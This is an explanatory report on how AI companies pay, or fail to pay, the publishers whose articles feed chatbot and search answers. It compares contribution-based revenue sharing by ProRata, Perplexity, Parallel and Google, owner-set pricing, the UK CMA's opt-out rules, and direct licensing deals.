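# Paying the people whose writing feeds AI answers, and how payment affects the supply of reliable information

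## How writing reaches an AI answer and how its authors have been paid

An AI answer is text that a chatbot, search engine or AI agent writes in reply to a question, in place of a list of links. Most of its content comes from what people wrote, such as news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and books. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. People who read such an answer often have no reason to open the pages it draws on. Visits to those pages used to fund much of the writing on the open web. As visits shrink, publishers, economists and regulators are arguing over whether AI companies should pay for the writing they use, whom they should pay, and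 by what rule.

In an invented example, a reporter at a regional newspaper spends three weeks establishing that the drinking water in four of a town's schools contains too much lead, and the paper publishes the article on its website. A year later, a parent asks a chatbot whether the water at the local school is safe. The article can reach the chatbot's answer in two ways.

### Training and retrieval

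One way an article can reach an AI answer is through training. An AI company's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, copies the article, and the company adds it to the training data, the text from which a model learns its parameters. A training program gives the model one stretch of text after another, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. The article's effect is a small adjustment spread over billions of parameters and mixed with the adjustments from millions of other documents, and the model contains no file of the article itself. Companies often follow this with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of text, which changes the parameters in the same way.

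Even a diffuse trace of a text can affect a model's answers. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites research in which language models answered questions about copyrighted books better when those books had been in their training data. The trace is also hard to remove. Google told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could keep a publisher's pages out of future fine-tuning of the models behind its AI search features, but could not feasibly remove pages already added. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers more control but does not require it to remove pages already added.

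The other route is retrieval, also called grounding. When the parent asks the question, the system turns it into search queries, finds pages in an index or fetches them live, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model uses these passages to write its answer, usually with links to some of the pages. The system needs the article when the parent asks, or at least a recent copy. If the paper corrected a figure yesterday, the answer can include the correction, which a model trained last year could not supply from its parameters alone.

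OpenAI runs separate crawlers for these purposes. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. In robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch, a site can admit the search crawler and refuse the training one. OpenAI warns that these rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user starts the visit. Search Engine Land reports that Google's main crawler gathers pages for both the search index and AI training, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from ordinary search. Google does offer other controls. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, site owners worldwide could withhold their pages from AI answers in Google search.

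The newspaper can see very little of what happens on the training route, and the parent can see nothing. The newspaper's server log shows that GPTBot fetched the article on a certain day, but not whether OpenAI kept the copy or what difference the copy made to the model. OpenAI knows what is in its training data, but it too would have to estimate the article's share of a given answer, because no record inside the model links an answer to the texts behind it.

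Retrieval is easier to trace, though the AI company holds most of the records. It can log the search queries, the pages its system fetched and the links it displayed. The parent sees only the links, while the newspaper sees any fetch of its page and any click that follows, and depends on what the company chooses or is obliged to report for the rest. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced counts of impressions, the number of times a site's pages appeared in AI features, but not of clicks. Google added clicks on 1 December 2026, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). It still withholds individual questions for privacy reasons and groups them into topics. Microsoft's Bing gives site owners a "citation share", the percentage of all citations for a given query that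 went to their site, according to the marketing agency ROI Revolution.

Citations are an incomplete record of use. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 548,000 pages in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. Pachal cautions against treating the other 85% as worthless. A separate study of 1.4 million prompts found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit, the discussion site, to understand topics but rarely credited it. A chatbot may also get a newspaper's article through a broker. Brokers such as Exa and Parallel crawl the web and sell what they collect, often to AI developers; Exa charges $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text. The newspaper's log then shows the broker's crawler, and the newspaper may never learn which chatbot used its reporting.

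### The exchange of pages for readers

Long before chatbots, search engines copied pages to build their indexes, and most publishers let them do so without charge. In return, the search engines displayed a title, a line or two of text and a link. Some people clicked the link, and the publisher earned money from their visits through advertisements, subscriptions or donations. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says publishers "tolerated and even encouraged" indexing because it increased their traffic. Some publishers told the CMA that they had agreed to crawling only for that limited purpose, and that use in AI answers goes beyond it.

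Publishers benefited from the exchange even where they complained about it. When Google closed its news aggregator in Spain, visits to news outlets fell by 8% to 14%, according to studies that Peukert reviews.

An AI answer can replace a visit to the newspaper's website. Once the parent has read which four schools failed the lead test, they have little reason to click the link underneath. The trade calls this a zero-click search because the user gets an answer without visiting a website. The newspaper supplied the content, but the search engine or chatbot has the user, to whom it can show advertisements or sell a subscription. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) builds a theoretical model of this mechanism, in which traffic finances the production of pages and AI answers reduce that traffic.

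Publishers often support the complaint with the ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent back. *The crawl-to-click gap*, from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, put that ratio at 38,000 to one for the AI company Anthropic in July 2025. By May 2026 it was 11,122 to one for Anthropic, 857 to one for OpenAI and five to one for Google, according to TechnologyChecker (2026), which used Cloudflare's data. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), drawing on the same source, reports that nearly half of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 was for training and under 4% was for users' live questions. Fetching a page for training does not send readers to it, and a page fetched once for an index may serve thousands of answers. The ratio is therefore good evidence that training brings publishers few visits in return, but poor evidence of how many readers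 any particular answer has kept from a page.

Google disputes that its AI features break the exchange. It says that they send billions of clicks to websites every week, and that half of the sites appearing in them daily get a higher click-through rate there (clicks divided by impressions) than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not find a higher rate on most of the websites he checked, though he does not present them as a fair sample. Neither of Google's figures measures what concerns publishers, which is how many people would have visited if Google had shown only links. Wilson-Beales points out that Google's click data cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced. Researchers have to infer that from comparisons. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses one to estimate that English Wikipedia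 lost about 5% of its search traffic.

### Who does the writing, and what it costs

"The source" in these disputes can mean several parties with different interests. The reporter in the example draws a salary, while a freelancer would get a fee. The newspaper usually owns or controls the rights, sells the advertising and would sign any deal with an AI company, so the money it receives may not reach the reporter. Peukert cites a long line of research finding that publishers and other intermediaries capture much of the revenue from copyright. An author may also want as many readers as possible, while the publisher wants to restrict supply and charge more.

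Nobody pays the volunteers who edit Wikipedia or most of the programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow. Both sites publish these contributions under licences that allow reuse with credit and under the same terms. Visits still matter, because a Wikipedia reader may correct an error and become an editor, or see the appeal for funds and give to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. People who answer questions also like to know that someone reads their answers. A payment to the host could keep the servers running without giving people more reason to edit, donate or answer questions.

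Paid writing has long had the economic problem that almost all of the cost is in the first copy. Suppose the lead investigation costs the newspaper $15,000 in wages, travel and laboratory fees. Serving the article to one more reader costs a fraction of a cent. If each visit brings in five cents of advertising, the paper needs 300,000 visits to break even. If a third of those readers get what they need from AI answers instead, the paper earns $10,000 but has still spent $15,000. An editor who expects this may not commission the next investigation.

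But when an extra reader costs nothing to serve, any price that turns the reader away denies them the benefit of the text without saving anybody money. Copyright is a compromise between the two problems. It gives the owner an exclusive right to the text, typically for the author's life plus 70 years, so that sales can cover the cost of producing the first copy, but some people go without.

Copyright protects the way a text expresses facts but not the facts themselves, and this gap in the compromise matters a great deal for AI answers. The newspaper owns its sentences about the lead level in a school's tap water, but a rival paper, a neighbour or a chatbot may state that level in other words. Courts are separately working out whether copying a text to train a model needs permission. Verbatim copying looks like the smaller threat to sales. Peukert notes that extracting the first Harry Potter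 book from a language model would take at least 17 minutes, some skill and about $30, while a used copy sells for less than $2. That is a fair reason to doubt that chatbots will replace novels by reproducing them, but it has much less bearing on the lead investigation, where one restated sentence may be all the parent wanted.

### What a payment can be for

People who agree that AI companies should pay may still want the money to do different things.

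Payment can compensate for past use. On this view, an AI company that has already copied an article and gained from it owes the owner something, whatever happens next. But paying now can't change how many such articles there were to train on. Peukert emphasizes this difference between the existing stock of works and the flow of new ones, and argues that public policy should aim at the flow.

An AI company can buy access to writing. It pays the owner's price for an archive behind a paywall, a reliable feed of today's news, or freedom from a lawsuit. Peukert counts at least $300 million in deals that AI developers had signed with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors by September 2025. Access is worth most where the text is hard to get or replace, so the price depends on bargaining position and may have little to do with what the text cost to write. By October 2026 the big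 agreements seemed to be slowing, as Pachal describes, and interest had moved towards fees for each time a text is used in an answer.

Payment can also encourage future writing, but only if whoever decides whether to do the next piece of work expects that doing it will bring in more money than not doing it.

A scheme can meet one of these aims and fail another. A court settlement over copied books may compensate their authors fully without giving any of them a reason to write another. A flat annual fee for a newspaper's archive buys access, but the owner collects the same sum whether the newsroom grows or shrinks. A public grant for local reporting would encourage new investigations but would not pay for past use. A fee per citation would reward articles that answer common questions. Unless the rate were very high, it probably would not pay for the lead investigation, which matters enormously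 to one town but which few people elsewhere will ask about.

There are four positions on these aims. Some people want AI companies to pay each source in proportion to what it contributed to an answer or to a model. Others want owners to set their own price and refuse anyone who will not meet it. A third group favours pooling, through either a collective or a compulsory licence. A collective licence covers many owners' works for one fee, which is divided by rule. The law grants a compulsory licence in return for a set payment, and owners cannot refuse it. Peukert argues for the compulsory kind. A fourth group opposes any general duty to pay, arguing that learning from published text and restating facts should stay free, and that payment would leave the public worse off overall.

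Payment by contribution works only if someone can measure contribution well enough to divide money by it. A pool also needs some such measure unless it pays equal shares. Owners who set their own price can do without one, but they need a buyer who cannot easily go elsewhere. The case for paying to protect future writing depends on evidence that AI answers have reduced new writing and that money would bring it back. It also matters which writing the money would support, because people who want to check what an AI system says need reliable sources that do not depend on that system or its maker. A payment rule that rewards sheer volume, or ties newspapers' income to the companies they report on, could leave them with fewer such sources.

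## The case for paying each source by its contribution

On this view, an AI company should pay a source according to how much it added to an answer. If the lead investigation supplied most of what the chatbot told the parent, the newspaper, however small, would get most of the money set aside for that answer's sources. In *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang argues that pay should be proportional to a provider's measurable effect on what the model gives its users, and should rise with the income from subscriptions and advertising. In Zhang's example, if a user generates $10 of revenue and one provider has 20% of the influence on the output, that provider receives $2.

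An AI company that paid every provider this way would hand over the whole $10. The schemes now in operation therefore include the fraction of revenue that the company agrees to share:

payment to a source = revenue from the answer × fraction shared × source's share of the contribution

If the company shares half, Zhang's provider gets $1. The first term, the revenue from an answer, is fairly clear when an advertisement appears beside the answer, but a subscription covers hundreds of answers. HITRECORD's *If AI businesses use your content or data*, a case for paying creators per output, accepts that the system would have to work out how much revenue each output brings in. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 400 questions. An even split assigns five cents to each answer, but the company could argue that most of the fee pays for help with coding and that a question about tap water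 earns it almost nothing.

Zhang focuses mainly on training, and calls for methods that use less computation to estimate which training examples influenced an output. The companies that have started paying by contribution pay mainly for retrieval, where they at least know which pages the model received.

### Why supporters reject lump sums

A buyer who pays once has to set the price before anyone knows which texts will prove useful. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) makes this argument about training data, and warns that 1% of the data might account for everything a model generates. An AI company buying the regional newspaper's archive would have no reason to value the lead article above a report of a council meeting. A year later, the company could see from parents' questions that the lead article was more useful, and could pay accordingly.

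Supporters also say that lump sums reward size and the ability to sue. Dmitry Shevelenko, chief business officer of the AI search company Perplexity, told Nieman Lab (*AI search engine Perplexity launches revenue sharing with six news publishers*, 2024) that OpenAI gave large sums to big names with the legal resources to sue it, while "everybody else gets nothing". Annelies Jansen of ProRata, a start-up that shares revenue with publishers, told Tobitt (*Prorata*, 2025) that negotiated deals require a legal team and so can't help the great majority of people who write. Parag Agrawal, the former head of Twitter who now runs the web-access broker Parallel, is also worried about the buyers. He asked in Fortune how anyone will compete if only a few large AI companies can afford the best content.

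All three were promoting an alternative to the deals they criticised. More independent support comes from Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025), who analysed 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They found that most of the value went to aggregators, the organisations that collect other people's work, and that documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Better measurement would not fix that by itself, because an AI company could credit a Reddit thread with perfect accuracy and still send all the money to Reddit.

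The third argument is that paying by contribution could guide what people write next. An editor can't tell from a flat fee which articles were useful, but might be able to from a payment for each answer with a record of the questions behind it. Shevelenko said that Perplexity would show publishers which queries used their pages, and that this would be a healthier guide than search rankings because it meant "incentivizing the production of facts". Parallel promises to pay more for content that is hard to replace. Under such a rule, the newspaper would earn more by testing the water in a fifth school than by rewriting a national story that 200 other sites already carry.

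But contribution pay moves risk from the AI company to the publisher. Media Operator's *Are AI Platforms' Rev Shares a Good Move for Publishers?* points out that under a revenue share the company pays only when people use its product. A newspaper that gets a lump sum can use it to fund the investigation into lead, but one that gets a revenue share has to spend the $15,000 first and hope that people use the product and ask about lead. The early schemes showed that this risk was large.

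### ProRata and Perplexity

In December 2024, ProRata launched Gist.ai, an AI search engine that answers only from material licensed by publishers and earns money from advertisements. ProRata (2025), in a summary of its terms for news publishers, says that content owners "always receive" half of revenues. According to Jansen's *Where to next*, ProRata keeps the other half to run the technology and divides the publishers' half in proportion to each one's contribution to the answer. If an advertisement earns four cents and a newspaper's article supplied 60% of the answer, the newspaper gets 1.2 cents. Readers see the percentages in a bar beside the answer, which Jansen compares to a nutrition label. Every publisher gets the same terms and no upfront payment, and the arrangement doesn't cover training.

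Publishers signed up readily, since joining required little of them. Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata's generative AI licensing model* reports that the scheme covered 500 publications by June 2025. Its audience was small: Digiday cites an outside estimate of about 36,000 visits to Gist.ai in April 2025, though ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, claimed 100,000 visitors in May. At the five cents a visit assumed earlier for the newspaper, 36,000 visits would bring in $1,800, of which all 500 publications would share $900. Gross said payments would begin at the end of June but declined to say how much advertising revenue there was.

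He expected growth to come from placing Gist on publishers' websites, and ProRata has gone in that direction. Ads of Brands' *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's New Ad Format* (2026), a reprinted company announcement, describes a bar of suggested questions inside an article, some of them sponsored. A reader who taps a question gets an answer drawn from that publisher's content. ProRata said in June 2026 that it was on track to serve 500 million questions by the end of the month. This may be a good advertising product, but when one publisher supplies the whole answer there is no credit to divide, so its success would be little evidence for paying by contribution.

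Perplexity began with a simpler rule. Under the programme it announced in July 2024, advertisers sponsored follow-up questions beneath its answers, and a participating publisher received a percentage of the advertising revenue whenever an answer cited one of its pages. Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers' share of ad revenue* reports that two cited pages earned double the percentage, up to a cap on the total for each query. Two publishing executives said the cap was 25%, but Perplexity kept the rate per page secret.

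Suppose the rate was 5% and the advertisement earned ten cents. A publisher with two cited pages would get one cent. If participating publishers had eight cited pages between them, they would be due 40%, over the 25% cap. Reducing the payments evenly to meet the cap would cut the amount for each page from half a cent to about a third of a cent. The rule pays the same for every cited page, whether it supplied the whole answer or just a date.

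In August 2025 Perplexity added a second scheme, Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription linked to its web browser, Comet. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reports that the company set aside $42.5 million for the first publishers to join, from sales of Comet Plus and its more expensive Pro and Max subscriptions. After that, publishers would receive 80% of Comet Plus revenue, or $4 of each $5 fee. At that rate, the initial pool equalled publishers' share of a year's fees from about 885,000 subscribers. Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works* instead reports that the 80% applies to pooled revenue from all three subscriptions. The difference could be large, because Pro and Max customers get Comet Plus at no extra charge.

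Perplexity divides the Comet Plus money according to three kinds of use: a person visits the publisher's site through the Comet browser, a search answer cites the publisher, or Comet's AI assistant uses the content to complete a task. Jessica Chan, who runs Perplexity's publisher partnerships, indicated that these uses are weighted differently but would not give the weights. She said publishers could make "millions" from Comet Plus. She also confirmed that the older advertising programme had paid publishers, though the total was "not a humongous number yet".

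Perplexity began phasing out advertisements in late 2025 and has no plans to bring them back, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Keyword's *Perplexity phases out ads on its AI search platform*. That leaves no advertising revenue to share with publishers. Perplexity had once justified the advertisements by saying that subscriptions alone could not sustain revenue sharing, according to TechRound, but Comet Plus now depends on subscriptions alone. It opened with its first publishers on 1 October 2025, PPC Land reported, and Perplexity does not appear to have published how much the pool has paid since then.

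### O'Reilly and Parallel

O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and courses, pays authors by contribution within its subscription library. Its answer tool draws on the works in that library, and the company pays royalties to the authors whose material an answer uses. O'Reilly already paid royalties based on what subscribers read and watched, so answers became another kind of use. This is easier than paying for material from the open web because the company knows who wrote each work and already has a contract to pay them.

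In May 2026 Parallel launched Index, a more ambitious scheme to pay the owners of pages that its customers' AI agents read. These agents are programs that carry out tasks such as legal or financial research, and they may read dozens of pages for one task. Parallel (2026) says it estimates each source's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. A source earns more if it is hard to replace or if the agent's work is valuable. The launch partners included The Atlantic, the financial data company PitchBook and several writers of independent newsletters.

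Such a rule requires estimating both what the agent's work was worth and how much each source added to it. Parallel sells to developers, so it may not know whether an agent's report was used to decide on a large acquisition or was never read. Parallel didn't say in its launch announcement what money it divides or what fraction goes to sources, and it has given no payout figures. Fortune, which discloses that it belongs to Index, describes the payments as shared advertising revenue, which is puzzling because Parallel's customers are developers.

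### Google's AI contribution pilot

Google has a far larger audience than any of these companies, so its pilot is the most important test so far. *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* (Erickson, June 2026) announced that the company was trying a new arrangement with websites that help keep its AI answers fresh and factual. Google pays for pages used in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that participants get a panel in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, with a monthly earnings figure and some history. They can leave at any time.

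Most of what outsiders know about the payments comes from The Information, a technology news site. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) summarises its findings. About 100 publishers take part. One that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, a meaningful part of its revenue. Another, which joined a few months before the report, had received $50,000 to $60,000, which it did not consider a large part of its business. Several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. Sites with devoted readers in niches such as anime and gaming tended to do better.

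The figure of 0.1% of advertising revenue that spread with news of the pilot refers to the sites' own revenue, though it is easy to mistake for a share of Google's. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the original wording, which is that payments to several small to midsize sites come to less than a tenth of one percent of "their advertising revenue". A blog that earns $300,000 a year from advertisements would therefore receive under $300 a year from Google. Rijo points out that the figure describes only those sites, not the average participant. At 0.1%, the publisher earning $1 million from the pilot would need $1 billion in advertising revenue. Google has not disclosed what fraction of its own revenue it pays out, or whether it sets the payments as a fraction of revenue at all.

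The payments reach small sites, as supporters of contribution pay hoped, but some of the sums are too small to influence what anyone writes. Several larger publishers have declined to join because they hope Google will make a better offer.

Google's help document for the pilot also limits what counts as a contribution. A page earns money if it significantly shapes the answer as the model writes it. It earns nothing if Google's system uses it only to confirm a fact or adds a link to it after the answer is written. Suppose a local blog restates the newspaper's lead test results, and the model writes its answer from the blog, then checks the figures against the newspaper's article and links to it. The blog could be paid, but the newspaper would get nothing, even though it paid for the laboratory tests and its article gave Google a reason to trust the figures.

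### When the payer does the measuring

Except for O'Reilly, each of these companies runs the system that uses the pages, estimates how much the pages contributed, and pays based on that estimate. Publishers can see some of the results but little of the calculation behind them.

| Scheme | What a publisher can see | What the company has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ProRata | Its percentage of each answer | Total advertising revenue |
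| Perplexity's advertising share | That pay rises with each cited page, up to a cap | Rate per page, total paid |
| Comet Plus | The 80% share and the three kinds of use | Weight of each use, total paid |
| Parallel Index | Which queries used its pages, how often, and how unique its contribution was | Fraction of revenue shared, total paid |
| Google's pilot | Monthly earnings | Formula, rate, total paid |

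The sharpest complaints are about Google. Participants told The Information that their payments rise and fall from month to month without explanation and that they have no idea how Google calculates them. Schwartz also reports that an executive at one participating publisher believes Google is testing an arrangement in which it alone sets the price of what it uses. Brookings published a broader complaint that platforms valued journalism only by the traffic between platforms and publishers, and that publishers accepted this, which cost them enormously.

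Platforms have measured what they owe for years, and Jansen cites YouTube and Spotify as precedents for ProRata. YouTube pays video makers based on views, which are events it can count, and a video maker can compare that count with other evidence, such as comments. But a source's contribution to an AI answer has to be estimated. If one method puts it at 23%, another reasonable method might give 12% or 40%, and a publisher who suspects an error has no other evidence to compare the estimate with.

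How much a payer gains from underestimating a source's contribution depends on the payment rule. ProRata owes publishers half of its advertising revenue however it divides the credit, so it saves nothing by underrating one newspaper. It could still favour a publisher it wanted to keep, but the extra money would come from another publisher's share. Comet Plus works the same way as long as Perplexity reports the revenue honestly. But under Perplexity's advertising scheme, the company kept more whenever an answer cited pages from outside the programme. Shevelenko said that there was no plan to rank partners' pages above others, but he did not discuss the incentive to rank them lower. Google has announced no fixed pool, so it may pay less if it raises the threshold for a "significant" contribution. The lack of a published formula is therefore a more serious problem in Google's pilot than in ProRata's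 scheme.

The companies' main reply is transparency. Agrawal told Fortune that contribution is hard to estimate, which is part of the reason to begin by showing site owners how agents use their pages. Any owner can look up a domain on Index. ProRata has its attribution bar and an online portal for partners. Google told Davies and Guaglione that its scheme is an early pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content. The companies also have a reasonable argument for keeping part of a formula private, since publishers who knew it exactly could write pages to suit it. Some participants in Google's pilot already hope to learn what its AI gives weight to and adapt their content to match.

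These replies have some force, but a newspaper that can see its score cannot necessarily check it. An attribution bar that reads 60% looks the same whether the method behind it is good or bad. Zhang's paper calls for payments that outsiders can audit and public institutions that inspect the systems, and suggests that AI companies and data providers could keep the payment records jointly. An auditor would need the formula, the pages the system retrieved for a sample of answers, and the revenue attached to each answer. The auditor could then recalculate the payments without publishing the formula or users' questions. This would expose arithmetic errors and favouritism, but it would not show whether the formula measures contribution, which is a technical question about attribution.

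Another possibility is for one company to measure each source's contribution and another to pay for it. ProRata has told publishers that it intends to sell attribution to other AI companies as an independent service, though it would still depend on those companies for its fees.

Publishers can also leave a scheme whose measurements they distrust. ProRata answers only from licensed material, so a publisher that leaves takes its articles out of the answers. A publisher that leaves Google's pilot loses the payments, but Google can keep using its pages unless the publisher also gives up appearing in Google's AI answers.

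## The case for letting owners set their own price

If the newspaper could keep its lead investigation out of AI answers without much harm to itself, nobody would have to estimate how much of an answer came from the article. The newspaper would name a price, and the AI company would pay it or do without the article. Supporters of this view want writing to be sold like houses and photographs, whose owners can refuse to sell and can bargain over the price.

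Suppose the newspaper expects AI answers to cost it $5,000 in lost advertising, as in the earlier example, and the AI company expects to earn $8,000 more with the article than without it. Any price between $5,000 and $8,000 leaves both better off. If the article would bring the company only $3,000, there is no sale, and the newspaper keeps the article for its own readers. The two sides don't have to agree on a formula or trust each other's measurements.

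Owners who bargain can also get benefits that a contribution formula would leave out. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who has logged 99 AI content deals, gives an example in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Under OpenAI's agreement with the local business review site Yelp, someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can press a button to request a quote through Yelp. Those customers may be worth more to Yelp than any fee per citation.

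Brookings argues that publishers act as if they have less bargaining power than they do, because AI systems need a continuous supply of good writing. That is true of publishers as a group, but a single newspaper's power depends on what the AI company would lose without the newspaper's article. If the company can copy the article anyway, it loses nothing by refusing to pay. If a local blog has restated the test results, as copyright allows, an answer drawn from the blog may be nearly as good, and the company might offer only $500 for the original. The newspaper would reject that offer and still lose readers to the answer.

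### Whether an owner can refuse

A site can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file can't stop them. A company that handles the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can refuse to deliver the pages. According to Brookings, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025. A newspaper loses little by blocking a company that sends it hardly any readers. But Google sends it many, and for years a site could not keep its content entirely out of Google's AI answers without harming its place in ordinary search.

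Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has tried to separate the two. Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, most of which took effect on 3 December 2026, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding. Google may not lower a site in its ordinary results for withholding pages, or obtain those pages from another supplier. The order covers AI answers shown to people in the UK and runs until October 2030. However, the CMA still allows Google to use open-source datasets, even if they contain withheld pages.

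The control that Google released worldwide in August requires a publisher to leave AI Overviews, AI Mode and the related features together or stay in all of them (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). The CMA's order will also require controls for single pages from March 2027. The newspaper could then withhold its lead investigation and leave its weather reports and event listings in AI answers. Google objected that page controls would mean constantly recrawling sites, at a cost to everyone, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence of that.

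Many publishers also wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding, partly so that they could bargain over each. Google replied that some would free-ride by allowing grounding, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. The CMA did not require this further split. It also rejected the more drastic remedy of making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Several publishers and trade groups said that separate crawlers would make Google's compliance easier to check, and one group pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft already have them. The CMA concluded that better controls would cost materially less than separate crawlers, since even a small extra load on each site adds up across the web.

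An owner can therefore refuse Google, but refusing is still expensive. Google says that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that one site that opted out estimated those features had been sending 21% of its clicks, though its regular listings may have gained some clicks afterwards. If the newspaper gets 100,000 clicks a month from Google and the same share applies, opting out puts 21,000 of them at risk, worth $1,050 at five cents each. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* cites one analyst who thinks a site that opts out would probably also disappear from the Top Stories shown inside AI Overviews, though Google has not confirmed this.

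If the newspaper opts out alone, it doesn't win back the readers it has already lost to AI answers, because Google can write the answers from other pages. The newspaper gives up $1,050 a month, while Google loses one source among many. This leaves the newspaper in a weak position to ask for money, which would improve only if many publishers opted out together.

Few publishers seem to have tried leaving Google's AI search features. "Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, said in the autumn, because nobody knew how many clicks they would lose. Google has since added click counts to its reports. Appearances in AI search features had risen on all the sites that Wilson-Beales checked, while click-through rates had fallen on most of them. A publisher can now see how many clicks it would give up by leaving, but not how many readers it would win back. David Buttle,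 who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google's strategy is to send just enough readers to keep publishers in without their asking for payment.

The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' negotiating position. Some respondents to its consultation doubted this and asked it to speed up work on fair terms, including payment. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued that in the European Union, Google's bargaining power had undermined publishers' existing legal right to refuse or to demand a fee. The CMA replied that it would monitor what publishers earn and bring forward further measures if necessary.

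In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating the same problem, looking at whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for staying out of its AI summaries, according to *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025). The Next Web's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* reports that the following July the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would make them do so. The European Publishers Council had complained that some other AI companies sign licences while Google relies on its control of search to get the same material, according to PYMNTS. If that is right, the difference between the companies supports the theory behind owner-set prices, which is that AI companies pay the owners who are able to refuse them.

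### Direct contracts

The largest known sums come from contracts between one publisher and one AI company. News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed with OpenAI in 2024 for a reported $250 million or more over five years. It later signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). Kelly also lists a $100 million deal between The New York Times and Google.

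The OpenAI contract brings News Corp about $50 million a year, which is modest next to the revenue of a large media company. Kelly says it should be judged as profit, because News Corp has already paid for the articles and delivering them costs very little. He thinks it could exceed what most of the company's publications earn. A fixed fee is also certain, whereas Kelly knew of no publisher that ProRata had paid under its revenue-share scheme by September 2026.

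Some newer contracts base payment on use. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, signed a usage-based deal in 2026 covering Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant. Google's first AI deals with news publishers, announced in December 2025, extend existing partnerships, with no mention of licensing.

It is hard to tell how much of this money pays for writing and how much pays to avoid or end a lawsuit. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Jia and colleagues found litigation connected with four of the 73 deals they studied, and took this as a sign that the parties were hedging against a court case. A price set under threat of a lawsuit depends on the publisher's chance of winning and its legal budget, as well as what its articles are worth.

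A contract doesn't protect the publisher's traffic, either. According to Brookings, publishers with deals at first received noticeably more clicks from AI products than publishers without deals. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost gone, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. A publisher that accepted a lower fee because it also expected readers would have made a poor bargain.

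Secrecy makes bargaining harder. Jia and colleagues collected 73 deals, 57 of which have no public price. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, so it has seen many prices, while a publisher negotiating its first contract may have seen none.

Publishers' deals with AI companies have also changed. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the real decline may be smaller than these figures suggest. He sees the money moving towards retrieval, though he doesn't think training deals are finished. This shift helps owners who want to set a price, because an AI company that needs current news has to keep coming back for it, whereas a newspaper has little left to withhold once a model has learned from an article.

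### Pay per crawl

A newspaper with no legal department can instead charge for each page a crawler fetches. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site set its own price, from $0.001 a page, and charge more for some pages than others. Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money on. In November 2026 the service was still in closed beta, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026), which summarises a guide from the advertising-software organisation Prebid. Cloudflare had not disclosed its cut or named any crawler that pays. Amazon Web Services offers a similar charge, payable in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

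A site that already uses Cloudflare can adopt this by changing its settings, without negotiating. Charging per visit also avoids the main weakness of the contribution schemes, because the newspaper can check each charge against its own server log.

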